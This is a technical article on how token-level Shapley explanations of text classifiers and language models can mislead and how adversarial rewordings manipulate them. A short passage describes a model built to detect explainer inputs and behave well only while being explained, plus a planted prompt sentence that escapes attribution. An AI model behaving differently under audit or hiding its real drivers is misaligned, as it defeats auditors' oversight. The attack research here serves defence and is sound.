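# How adversarial inputs make token-level Shapley explanations misleading, and how to test for it

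## What a token-level Shapley explanation says, and how it can mislead

A token-level Shapley explanation gives each word or piece of a word in a text a number, which is its share of the credit for a model's output. The shares follow a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee brought the rule to a wide machine-learning audience in 2017 under the name SHAP, and people now apply it to film reviews, financial text and chatbot prompts. Readers can easily take the numbers to mean more than the rule supports. Someone who controls the text, the model or the explanation software can also deliberately make the numbers point to the wrong words.

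### Texts as scores

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. To explain it, one can treat it as a function that takes a text and returns a number, called the score. A review classifier might return a positive score for a favourable review and a negative score for a hostile one. Text classifiers process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The same setup applies to a large language model, which takes some text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post from Mindful Modeler, uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. The most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. To explain the model's output, we choose one possible next token and use the logarithm of its probability as the score.

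Other scores are possible. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asks models to choose between flight A and flight B and scores each prompt by the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to the probability of "B". Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, score whole written answers by how similar the model's answer to a shortened prompt is to its answer to the complete one. The choice of score matters because the explanation accounts only for that score.

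The explainer is a procedure, separate from the model, that computes the attributions by running the model on many versions of the text, each with some tokens missing. N is the set of all n tokens, S is any subset of them, and the value function v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S remain. The attributions also depend on whether a missing token is deleted, masked or replaced with another word. Naudot and colleagues point out that the empty string is still a valid input to a language model, so v(∅) need not be zero. The explanation divides the difference between v(N) and v(∅) among the tokens.

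### The formula and its four properties

The Shapley value of token i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in score when token i joins the tokens in S. The fraction is a weight, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) interprets as the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i when all the tokens are added in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in score from adding token i, taken over all possible orders. Only the order in which tokens are added is random; each word keeps its place in the sentence. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, so for anything longer than a short sentence, explainers estimate the sum from a sample.

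The rule has four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the whole difference goes to some token or other.
- Symmetry: two tokens that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- Null player: a token that never changes the score of any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if one adds two scoring functions together, each token's values add as well.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. The theorem settles how to divide v once someone has chosen it, but not whether v was the right thing to divide, so it doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

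The four properties are guaranteed only if the same subset always gets the same score. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a subset's score can change from one run to the next. In the sum over all tokens, the score of each partial text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel only if they are equal. Naudot and colleagues show that the two scores generally differ when the chatbot generates a fresh random answer each time, so efficiency is no longer guaranteed. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the guarantee.

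### A worked example: "not bad film"

Suppose a review classifier is given the text "not bad film". It outputs 0 when no tokens are present, 0 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone and +2 for "not bad". Adding "film" never changes the output. The zero for "not" is plausible, since *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) notes that "not" carries no sentiment by itself in a real film review.

Since "film" has no effect, only the order of the other two words matters. In half of all orders, "not" comes before "bad". Here "not" adds 0, and "bad" raises the score from 0 to 2. In the other half, "bad" comes first and adds −2, and "not" then adds 4 by raising the score from −2 to 2. The average is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for "not" and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 for "bad". "Film" also gets 0. The values add up to 2, the score of the full text, as efficiency requires.

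| Token | Change when added to an empty text | Score lost when removed from the full text | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| bad | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Bad" affects the score and "film" does not, but both get zero in the last column, so anyone who reads only that column will conclude that they matter equally little. Deleting "film" leaves the score at 2, while deleting "bad" lowers it to 0. "Bad" gets zero because its contributions of −2 and +2 cancel. The null-player property guarantees only that an irrelevant token gets zero, so a token can get zero and still affect the score.

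The middle column doesn't solve the problem, though. Its entries add up to 6, three times the score being divided, because it credits both "not" and "bad" with an effect they produce together. Mohammadi reports all three numbers for every word of a prompt, which seems sensible.

The same happens with real text. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) uses a favourable line from a collection of film reviews, "aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed". In this line, "disappointed" gets negative credit, "won't" gets positive credit, and the pair gets a small positive credit of its own. The method handles negation better because it gives values to groups of tokens as well as to single ones, but there are so many groups that the credit of each is tiny.

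The gap can be large in current language models. Mohammadi added one sentence before the flight question, stating only that the respondent was a consumer. In the open-weight model Gemma 4 12B, this lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to near one half, but the sentence received only about 1% of the credit. It worked by changing how the model responded to all the other words, which a list of per-word shares cannot represent well.

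### Wrong by accident, and wrong on purpose

Shapley values can also credit an input that had no effect on the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies small classifiers that take on-off inputs (1 or 0) instead of texts, so every case can be checked. One classifier returns input 2 if input 1 is on and input 3 if input 1 is off. When inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 2 is off, the output is 0, and it would be 0 even if input 3 were off. Yet when the value function averages over all settings of the missing inputs, input 3 gets a Shapley value of 1/8, against −1/4 for input 1 and −3/8 for input 2. The 1/8 comes from settings in which input 1 is off, although input 1 is on here.

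From examples like this, Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are unfit for explanation wherever rigour matters. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one, and warns that such rankings can steer decision makers towards "the wrong causes of predictions". Sarpong and Commey take the milder view that two methods can disagree without either being in error, because they answer different questions. That seems right about the arithmetic. The value of 1/8 correctly measures how input 3 shifts the average over many settings, but it is a poor guide to whether input 3 contributed to this output, which is usually what a person reading an explanation wants to know. The Boolean examples don't show how often the problem arises in long texts.

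None of these errors was deliberate. An explanation is misleading if it points its reader to the wrong tokens, whatever the reason. The word "deceptive" is best kept for explanations that someone arranged to be wrong. Because the difference depends on how the attributions were produced, one of two identical lists could be deceptive and the other only misleading. A test that uses only the attributions can therefore detect the error but not the intent.

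Some developers train models to match explanations written by human experts, hoping to steer the model towards the right features. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, warns that this closely resembles an attack and may accidentally forge explanations, because the model might learn to produce the approved explanation while computing its answer from something else. By the definition above, such an explanation would be misleading but not deceptive.

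### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is a text that someone has deliberately written or altered to control the model's answer, the explanation of that answer, or both. An older, narrower definition covers only changes that are too small for people to notice and that flip the model's predicted class without changing the input's true class. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) starts from that definition and extends it to settings where people also see the explanation.

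Very small changes to a prompt can switch a model's answer. Mohammadi inserted four zero-width spaces, which readers cannot see, after the flight question. In the model Muse Glimmer, the probability of the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely answer. Mohammadi did this to test the model, but the same prompt would be an adversarial input if a travel agent had written it to sell a flight.

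An attacker can aim at the answer or at the explanation, and for each can try to change it or to leave it alone. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", name the combinations, and Noppel keeps the names in the 2026 dissertation:

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays the same** | No attack | Prediction-preserving attack |
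| **Answer changes** | Explanation-preserving attack | Dual attack |

A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation without changing the model's answer. This is possible because the answer depends only on v(N), the score of the full text, while the explanation depends on the scores of every subset of its words (eight for a three-word text). Efficiency fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the tokens.

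Suppose we replace "film" in the example with "flick", and the classifier scores "flick" alone at +3, "not flick" at +3 and "bad flick" at +1, but still scores "not bad flick" at 2. The formula then gives "flick" a value of 2, "not" 1 and "bad" −1. "Flick" ranks highest, even though deleting it would not change the score. Real inputs have far more subsets, most of them fragments that no one would write, and people usually don't check how the model scores them.

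An explanation-preserving attack changes the answer while the explanation still looks normal or hides the altered words. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that a changed answer ought to allow a changed explanation, because "why is this a cat?" and "why is this a dog?" are different questions. An explanation that stays the same when the answer changes is therefore odd. But readers could notice this only if they also had the original text, and most have only one text. For them, the practical question is whether the words that changed the answer appear near the top of the explanation's list.

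A dual attack changes both the model's answer and its explanation, typically so that the new explanation fits the wrong answer. Vadillo and colleagues regard this as the most direct extension of the adversarial example, because an explanation that agrees with the mistake can make a person more confident in it.

The boundaries between the table's cells are less clear than they look. Whether an answer flips is clear, but explanations differ by degrees, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. Besides adversarial inputs, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists poisoned training data, manipulated models and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular pattern in the input sets off) among the common threats to explanations.

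### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. It can have either property without the other.

The Shapley explanation for Mohammadi's flight question is implausible but quite possibly faithful. The prompt has 49 pieces, and in Muse Glimmer the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit, ignoring sign. The most influential piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B, which no customer would give as a reason for choosing a flight. This result does not seem to come only from the explainer showing missing words as underscores. When Mohammadi repeated the exercise on another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, with missing words left blank or replaced by random tokens, prices and times still got only a minority of the credit.

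The opposite combination, plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous because it gives readers no obvious reason to check it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) says that language models themselves can produce "plausible yet unfaithful confabulations". An attacker who understands the audience will try to produce explanations that are also plausible but unfaithful. Text makes this easier because, as Vadillo and colleagues note, language is ambiguous enough for several different explanations of one input to seem reasonable, so even an expert may have no grounds to object.

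### Who relies on these explanations

Auditors use attributions to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as an applicant's religion. A prediction-preserving manipulation helps anyone who wants to pass such a check, because it makes the explanation look more acceptable without changing the model's decisions. It can also harm the people subject to those decisions. In an example from Vadillo and colleagues, a model correctly rejects a loan request but the explanation is wrong, so the applicant tries to fix a deficiency that was not the reason for the rejection.

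Analysts investigating an incident work backwards from a bad output to the words that caused it, so an explanation-preserving attack does them the most harm. Security teams also have to worry about adversaries using explanation tools. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* counts adversaries among the users of these tools, alongside model builders and model users.

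Misleading explanations also affect people who must decide whether to accept an output. In finance, *Shapley in Context* (2026) proposes using Shapley values when a language model's output is itself a measure of risk, to show which parts of a text the risk comes from. A risk manager who gets a wrong figure with a sensible-looking breakdown has less reason to question the figure than one who gets no breakdown.

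## How tokens are removed and how the values are estimated

The breakdown that a risk manager sees is usually a bar chart with one bar per token. An explainer gets from the text to the chart in five steps:

1. Split the text into tokens, or into larger units such as words or sentences.
2. Choose which subsets of the tokens to try.
3. Write an altered text for each subset, with something standing in for the missing tokens.
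4. Run the model on every altered text and turn each output into a score.
5. Average the changes in score into one attribution per token.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) classifies a large family of explanation methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Using the Shapley value settles only the last of these, so the analyst must still choose the other two and decide how many subsets to sample.

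### What stands in for a missing token

A player can simply stay away from a game. A language model always needs some text to run on, so the explainer has to represent absence somehow. Take "The movie was bad" with "the" and "was" missing:

| Removal method | What the model receives | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | movie bad | Often broken, and the remaining words close up | Can reverse if a word like "not" goes |
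| Mask token | (gap) movie (gap) bad | The other words keep their places | Depends on whether the model has learned what a gap means |
| Baseline value | The same, with filler in the gaps | The other words keep their places | Unaffected only if the model treats the filler as neutral |
| Language-model infill | this movie looks bad | Intact | The new words bring meaning of their own |

Deletion does the most damage when a token is part of a number. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Removing the token "5" leaves "Age: 0", so the model responds as if the person were a newborn rather than someone of unknown age. TabSHAP therefore removes the whole field. Deletion can also leave a grammatical phrase with the wrong meaning, as when "not bad film" becomes "bad film".

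A mask token is a special symbol that replaces a missing word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls this kind of replacement standard for text but acknowledges that every removal method has some weakness. Mask tokens suit BERT, an older language model trained to guess hidden words, because they appeared constantly in its training. Most chatbots learned to predict the next token, without this symbol in their training.

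A baseline is a fixed filler value, such as the padding token used to make texts equal in length, or a string of zeros in place of the numbers that represent a word inside the model. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of a badly chosen baseline with the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3). With inputs 3 and 4, the output is w. The output drops to zero if the first input is 2 or the second is 3, so 2 and 3 are the natural baselines, and with them each input gets w/2. With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the first gets −w and the second gets 0. All four Shapley properties hold in both cases, so checking them would not expose the bad baseline. The paper's experiments used images and tables, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

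Infill avoids broken text by having a language model write replacements for the removed words. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 versions of each text without changing the kept words. Ten versions were meant to preserve the classifier's label and ten to change it. They then fitted a linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does, so their attributions are not Shapley values. Using BERT classifiers and 150 short texts, they compared the word rankings with the words human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on film reviews, against 0.529 for a version of SHAP. On toxic posts, the scores were 0.627 and 0.521.

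Agreement with annotators measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is. The attributions now also depend on a second model's predictions about which words would flip a label. That model may also refuse the task. A rival method that has a language model paraphrase the whole text failed on 86% of the toxic posts, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to safety filters.

Infill can also put back the word it is supposed to remove. In the "not bad film" example, "bad" alone scored −2 and "not bad" scored +2. If the language model fills the gap left by "not" with "not" a quarter of the time, and with something harmless otherwise, the average score for "bad" is −1 instead of −2. The Shapley value of "not" then falls from 2 to 1.5, and that of "bad" rises from 0 to 0.5. "Bad" now appears to have helped the review, although the classifier has not changed.

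### Why unfamiliar texts distort the scores

Many altered texts are unlike anything in the model's training data, and they strongly affect the Shapley values because the formula gives every subset size the same total weight. In a 20-token text, half the weight in each token's value goes to versions that keep at most nine of the other 19 tokens.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested how often removing tokens produces text that is improbable under Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model. They took 200 film-review sentences and removed between 10% and 50% of the tokens, starting with those that an explainer had ranked highest. They counted a changed text as unfamiliar if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. With KernelSHAP as the explainer and the instruction-tuned Gemma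 as the model, 81.4% of the texts were unfamiliar after deletion and 98.5% after masking. When another language model wrote replacements for the removed tokens, between 1.7% and 6.4% were unfamiliar.

For a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, almost nothing counted as unfamiliar under any method. But fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to odd language, so this result may only reflect the copy's reduced ability to distinguish odd language from ordinary language.

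Removing tokens can produce texts unlike those the model was trained on. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that the model never learned what to do with such texts, so its scores on them depend on things like its random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned. For example, suppose a BERT model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a bare mask token, which never occurred in that training data, so every explanation compares a word's score with a number that the data never determined. A more common complaint is that we cannot tell whether the score fell because information went missing or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal find this too weak because, for one particular trained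 model, there is no ambiguity: the words changed and the output changed with them.

Hase and colleagues also compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa, training ten copies of each with different random seeds. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and used accuracy to gauge how familiar the altered texts were to the models. Mask tokens worked well, as did editing the model's attention mask so that the missing tokens couldn't influence the computation. Accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeros than with mask tokens, and up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with the attention edit. Averaging over words that a language model filled in was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

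Infill's poor results seem to contradict the Gemma result. I suspect accuracy is the wrong measure for infill, because a fluent replacement can change what a sentence means, and then a model that changes its answer hasn't made a mistake.

Two remedies do not involve changing the removal method. In one, Hase and colleagues added altered texts to the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy.

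*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes a correction for missingness bias, a systematic drift of a model's answers towards certain classes when parts of the input are missing. The paper measures this bias by comparing how often the model picks each class on altered and on intact inputs. The correction is a small linear layer on top of the unchanged model, and it needs only the model's output scores. The layer is trained to give an altered input the class that the model gave to the intact one. The bias depends strongly on how much is missing, so a separate layer for each share of missing words works better than one for all. The method was tested on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, among other models, but the evidence that it improves SHAP explanations comes from brain scans. If the missing words did drive the answer, the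 original class is the wrong target. A single linear layer can correct only the general drift.

### One number for a whole answer

The Shapley formula needs a number. A classifier returns a score, but a chatbot returns text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to get a number in that case.

One way is to hold the answer fixed. The explainer takes the answer y that the model gave to the full prompt and computes how probable those same words are after the altered prompt:

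$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_S)$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer and x_S is the prompt with only the tokens in S. The model generates no new text, so sampling adds no randomness. However, the explainer needs access to the model's probabilities, and many commercial services return only text.

The other way is to generate a new answer to the altered prompt and score its similarity to the original answer, as Naudot and colleagues do. A typical measure turns both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This works with any chatbot. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on summaries and question answering, some of these text-only scores gave attributions that closely resembled those from probabilities. The models were small by today's standards, and the agreement varied by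 model and task.

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as voters that elect an answer to each altered prompt, so the answer need not be fixed in advance. A token gets credit for an answer when adding it makes that answer more probable. Drops in probability don't count, so the credits need not add up as Shapley values do. If we ignore drops in the score of "not bad film", "bad" gets 1 instead of 0 and "not" still gets 2, so the credits total 3 although the text scores 2.

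A language model can also grade each answer. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind a search answer, found that regenerating and grading a whole answer for every subset of sources was unstable. It instead breaks the displayed answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and computes all the subset scores from those ratings.

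### Which Shapley properties survive random answers

Similarity scores depend on partly random answers, so efficiency is guaranteed only if the explainer stores one answer per subset (see the previous section). Naudot and colleagues also check symmetry and the null-player property, and compare two methods that need less computation. One removes a single token at a time from the full text. The other computes Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the text and keeps everything outside the window in place.

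| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answer each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| One token removed at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

The sliding window breaks symmetry because a token at the edge of the text falls in fewer windows than one in the middle. Two tokens that play identical roles can therefore get different credit.

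The "yes" entries in the top row apply only to tokens whose measured effect is zero in every comparison. Naudot and colleagues prove that such tokens get a value of zero. But when answers are randomly sampled anew for each comparison, even an irrelevant token will rarely show an effect of exactly zero, because the two answers differ by chance. It will therefore usually get a small positive or negative value, which averages out only over many runs.

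Averaging several answers per subset makes the values steadier but does not restore the efficiency property. Storing answers makes the explanation look more stable than the model is, because one stored answer represents everything the model might have written. Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini with lists of 4 to 10 medical symptoms. The attributions from stored answers stayed closest to those from the full computation, while those from removing one symptom at a time fluctuated notably.

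### The cost, and three shortcuts

A text with d tokens has 2^d subsets, so a 20-token text needs 1,048,576 model runs, which take about 29 hours at ten runs a second. If the explainer doesn't store the results, it reruns each subset for many tokens, and the count rises to around 20 million.

The simplest shortcut is to average over m random orderings, or shuffles, instead of all possible ones:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[v(P_{j,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_{j,i})\bigr]$$

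P_{j,i} is the set of tokens that come before token i in shuffle j. Each shuffle takes about one model run per token, so 25 shuffles of a 20-token text take about 500 runs.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, turns the problem into a regression. It samples m subsets and looks for the attributions whose sums best predict the subsets' scores:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl[v(S_k)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S_k}\phi_i\Bigr]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

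The weighting enters through the sampling. The chance of drawing a subset S is proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

which favours subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. In a 20-token text, the explainer draws a subset of one token about five times as often as a subset of ten. Given every subset, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. Its practical advantage is that each run informs the estimates for all tokens at once, and the runs can go in parallel.

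Grouping neighbouring tokens reduces d. TextGenSHAP scores whole documents first, then sentences in the documents that matter, then words in the sentences that matter. Enouen and colleagues timed it on questions that came with ten documents, using 100 random orderings. With T5-XXL, plain sampling took 20.3 hours per question. Grouping cut this to about two hours, and reusing earlier answers as guesses for the model to check cut it further to 1.1 hours. With the smaller T5-large, the time fell from 12.3 hours to 10 minutes.

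Estimating values for whole documents instead of tokens can take very few model calls. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses 2ⁿ or 10n calls for n documents, whichever is smaller, so six documents take 60 calls. Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha (2026), in *mllm-shap*, group the tokens of recorded speech by sound and report that this makes the space of subsets 10 to 50 times smaller.

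Working from coarse to fine is risky because the explainer may never split a group with a low score. "Bad" got zero in the running example because its effects cancelled, and the same can happen to a whole sentence.

### The noise floor

Sampling also means that two runs of the explainer on the same text, with different random subsets, will give different attributions. The size of that difference is the noise floor, and for text it can be large enough to make the token ranking unreliable.

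In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran each explainer with five random seeds on BERT classifiers for Yelp restaurant reviews and for MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. They compared the resulting token rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

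| Explainer and budget | Rank correlation, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Tokens shared by two top-five lists, Yelp | Seconds per review, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 0.52 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 0.76 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| 25 random orderings | 0.84 | 0.75 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

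Earlier research usually used 25, 200 or 2,000 samples to estimate the values. With 200 samples, two runs on the same review agreed on about one of the five most important tokens.

Yang and colleagues found that stability had already dropped significantly at 20 tokens and generally kept falling as texts got longer. Their explanation is that single words and short phrases can greatly change a text classifier's output. A longer text contains more phrases, and each is less likely to appear intact in the sample, so much of the result depends on whether words such as "not" and "bad" happen to appear together.

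The usual error measure can hide this disagreement between runs. With 25 samples on Yelp, the mean squared difference between two runs rounded to 0.00, but the rankings were practically unrelated. A noise floor measurement should therefore compare rankings as well as values. *Shapley in Context* does this for a commercial chatbot by averaging the attributions over repeated runs and recording how far each token's rank in a single run is from its rank in the average.

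Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the attributions directly from the text. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same result for the same input. Those results can still be inaccurate, since the model's rankings correlated only 0.61 with the 25-ordering reference on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI.

The problem persists in models newer than the BERT generation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that rerunning the same estimator on the same model and input could change even the top-ranked feature, including when the model was highly confident. Better sampling did not remove the disagreement. They advise treating one SHAP run as a single draw from a distribution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also found weak results for KernelSHAP, using a Gemma model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. A language model had to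 rewrite about as many tokens to flip Gemma's classification when KernelSHAP chose the tokens as when they were chosen at random (44.1% and 44.6% with one of the rewriting models). Possible reasons include too few samples and altered texts unlike those Gemma was trained on.

### Three choices an adversary can exploit

Altered texts look different from ordinary ones, so an adversary can build a model that detects them and behaves well only while the explainer is running. Even if the model doesn't do this, whoever picks the removal method has some control over the token ranking. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluation results depend on how tokens are deleted or replaced, and that comparisons should use identical alterations.

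When the sampling budget is small, the estimated Shapley values can vary so much that two runs on the same input share only one of their top five tokens. Someone who wants a harmless-looking chart can then rerun the explainer with new seeds until one appears, without falsifying any numbers. The variation also makes manipulation harder to prove, because a change in the ranking counts as evidence only if it is larger than the normal difference between runs.

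The choice of score determines which changes in the output the explanation can detect. Suppose an assistant drafts a payment instruction, and a sentence planted in the prompt changes one digit of the account number. Removing that sentence leaves the draft almost identical, so a similarity score barely changes. The planted sentence gets almost no credit, and the tokens that shaped the rest of the draft rank highest.

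## Inputs that change the explanation but not the answer

An attacker who controls only the text can change the explanation without changing the prediction by replacing a few words with synonyms. Researchers have published such attacks on text classifiers since 2021, mostly against explainers other than SHAP. They disagree about whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

### Why the answer leaves the explanation open

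The model's score fixes only the sum of the Shapley values, so in a text with d tokens, d − 1 of the values can move freely without changing the score. Two tokens are enough to see this. Suppose a classifier gives an empty text 0, the first token alone 3, the second alone 1, and both together 4. The first token adds 3 if it comes first and 4 − 1 = 3 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The second adds 1 in either order, so its value is 1. Now the author replaces both words with synonyms, which score 1 and 3 alone and still 4 together:

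| | First token alone | Second token alone | Both together | Value of first | Value of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Synonyms | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The score is the same and the ranking has reversed. If the tokens score a and b alone and T together, their values are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{T + a - b}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{T - a + b}{2}$$

The gap between the two values is a − b, whatever T is. The classifier's answer depends on T, while the ranking depends on a − b, so an attacker can change one without changing the other. Replacing a single word can be enough, as the swap of "film" for "flick" showed.

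Most published attacks also let the sum of the Shapley values change, because they require only that the predicted class stay the same. If the classifier labels every score above 0 favourable, the score can fall from 4 to 1 without changing the label, so all d values are free to vary.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker looks for the rewording x′ of a text x whose explanation differs most from the original explanation:

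$$\max_{x'}\ D\bigl(\phi(x'),\phi(x)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x')=c(x),\quad \mathrm{sim}(x,x')\ge\delta,\quad m(x,x')\le\varepsilon d$$

Here D is a distance between two explanations, c is the predicted class, and sim measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. δ is the minimum similarity the attacker accepts, m is the number of changed words, and ε is the largest share of the text that the attacker may change.

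*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack called TextExplanationFooler. The distance between the two lists of attributions is (1 − r)/2, where r is their Pearson correlation. It is 0 when the lists follow the same pattern and 1 when they follow opposite ones. In the two-token example r is −1, so the synonyms produce the largest possible distance.

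XAIFooler, an attack from *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023), also requires that the words ranked highest in the original explanation still appear in the new one. Otherwise an attacker could replace "awful" with "dreadful" and count the disappearance of "awful" from the explanation as a success, although no reader would be misled.

### Three attacks on other explainers

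Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, built an attack called ExplainFooler and tested it on two explainers. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME removes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. From the rewordings that keep the predicted label, ExplainFooler picks one whose explanation differs greatly from the original's. As a baseline, they picked a rewording at random.

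The table gives the rank correlation between the old and new explanations for short film reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Share of words changed | Integrated Gradients, attack | Integrated Gradients, random | LIME, attack | LIME, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
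| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

In the top row, random synonyms account for more than half of the lost correlation. They lower the correlation for Integrated Gradients from 1 to 0.80, and the attack lowers it by another 0.15. The overlap between the top halves of the rankings changed even less. With up to 10% of the words changed, the attack left 77% of the top half in place and random synonyms left 81%, whereas two unrelated rankings would share 50%. With LIME and RoBERTa, another BERT-type model, the attack had no advantage once 40% to 50% of the words had changed (0.55 against 0.54).

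Burger and colleagues object that ExplainFooler gave LIME only 500 samples per text, which makes LIME look less stable than it is, and let the attack replace the top-ranked words themselves. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) repeats the complaint about the design. For XAIFooler, Burger and colleagues used 1,500 to 4,500 samples, depending on text length. They also reran LIME on the unchanged text to measure how much its explanations vary without an attack. Each cell in the BERT results below shows the share of top words that stayed in the top group and the rank correlation among the top words.

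| Texts | Top words compared | LIME rerun on the same text | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, about 230 tokens | 5 | 83%, 0.52 | 80%, 0.42 | 72%, 0.31 |
| Symptom descriptions, about 29 tokens | 3 | 85%, 0.76 | 80%, 0.59 | 74%, 0.46 |
| Sentences labelled for gender bias, about 11 tokens | 2 | 87%, 0.85 | 75%, 0.70 | 71%, 0.48 |

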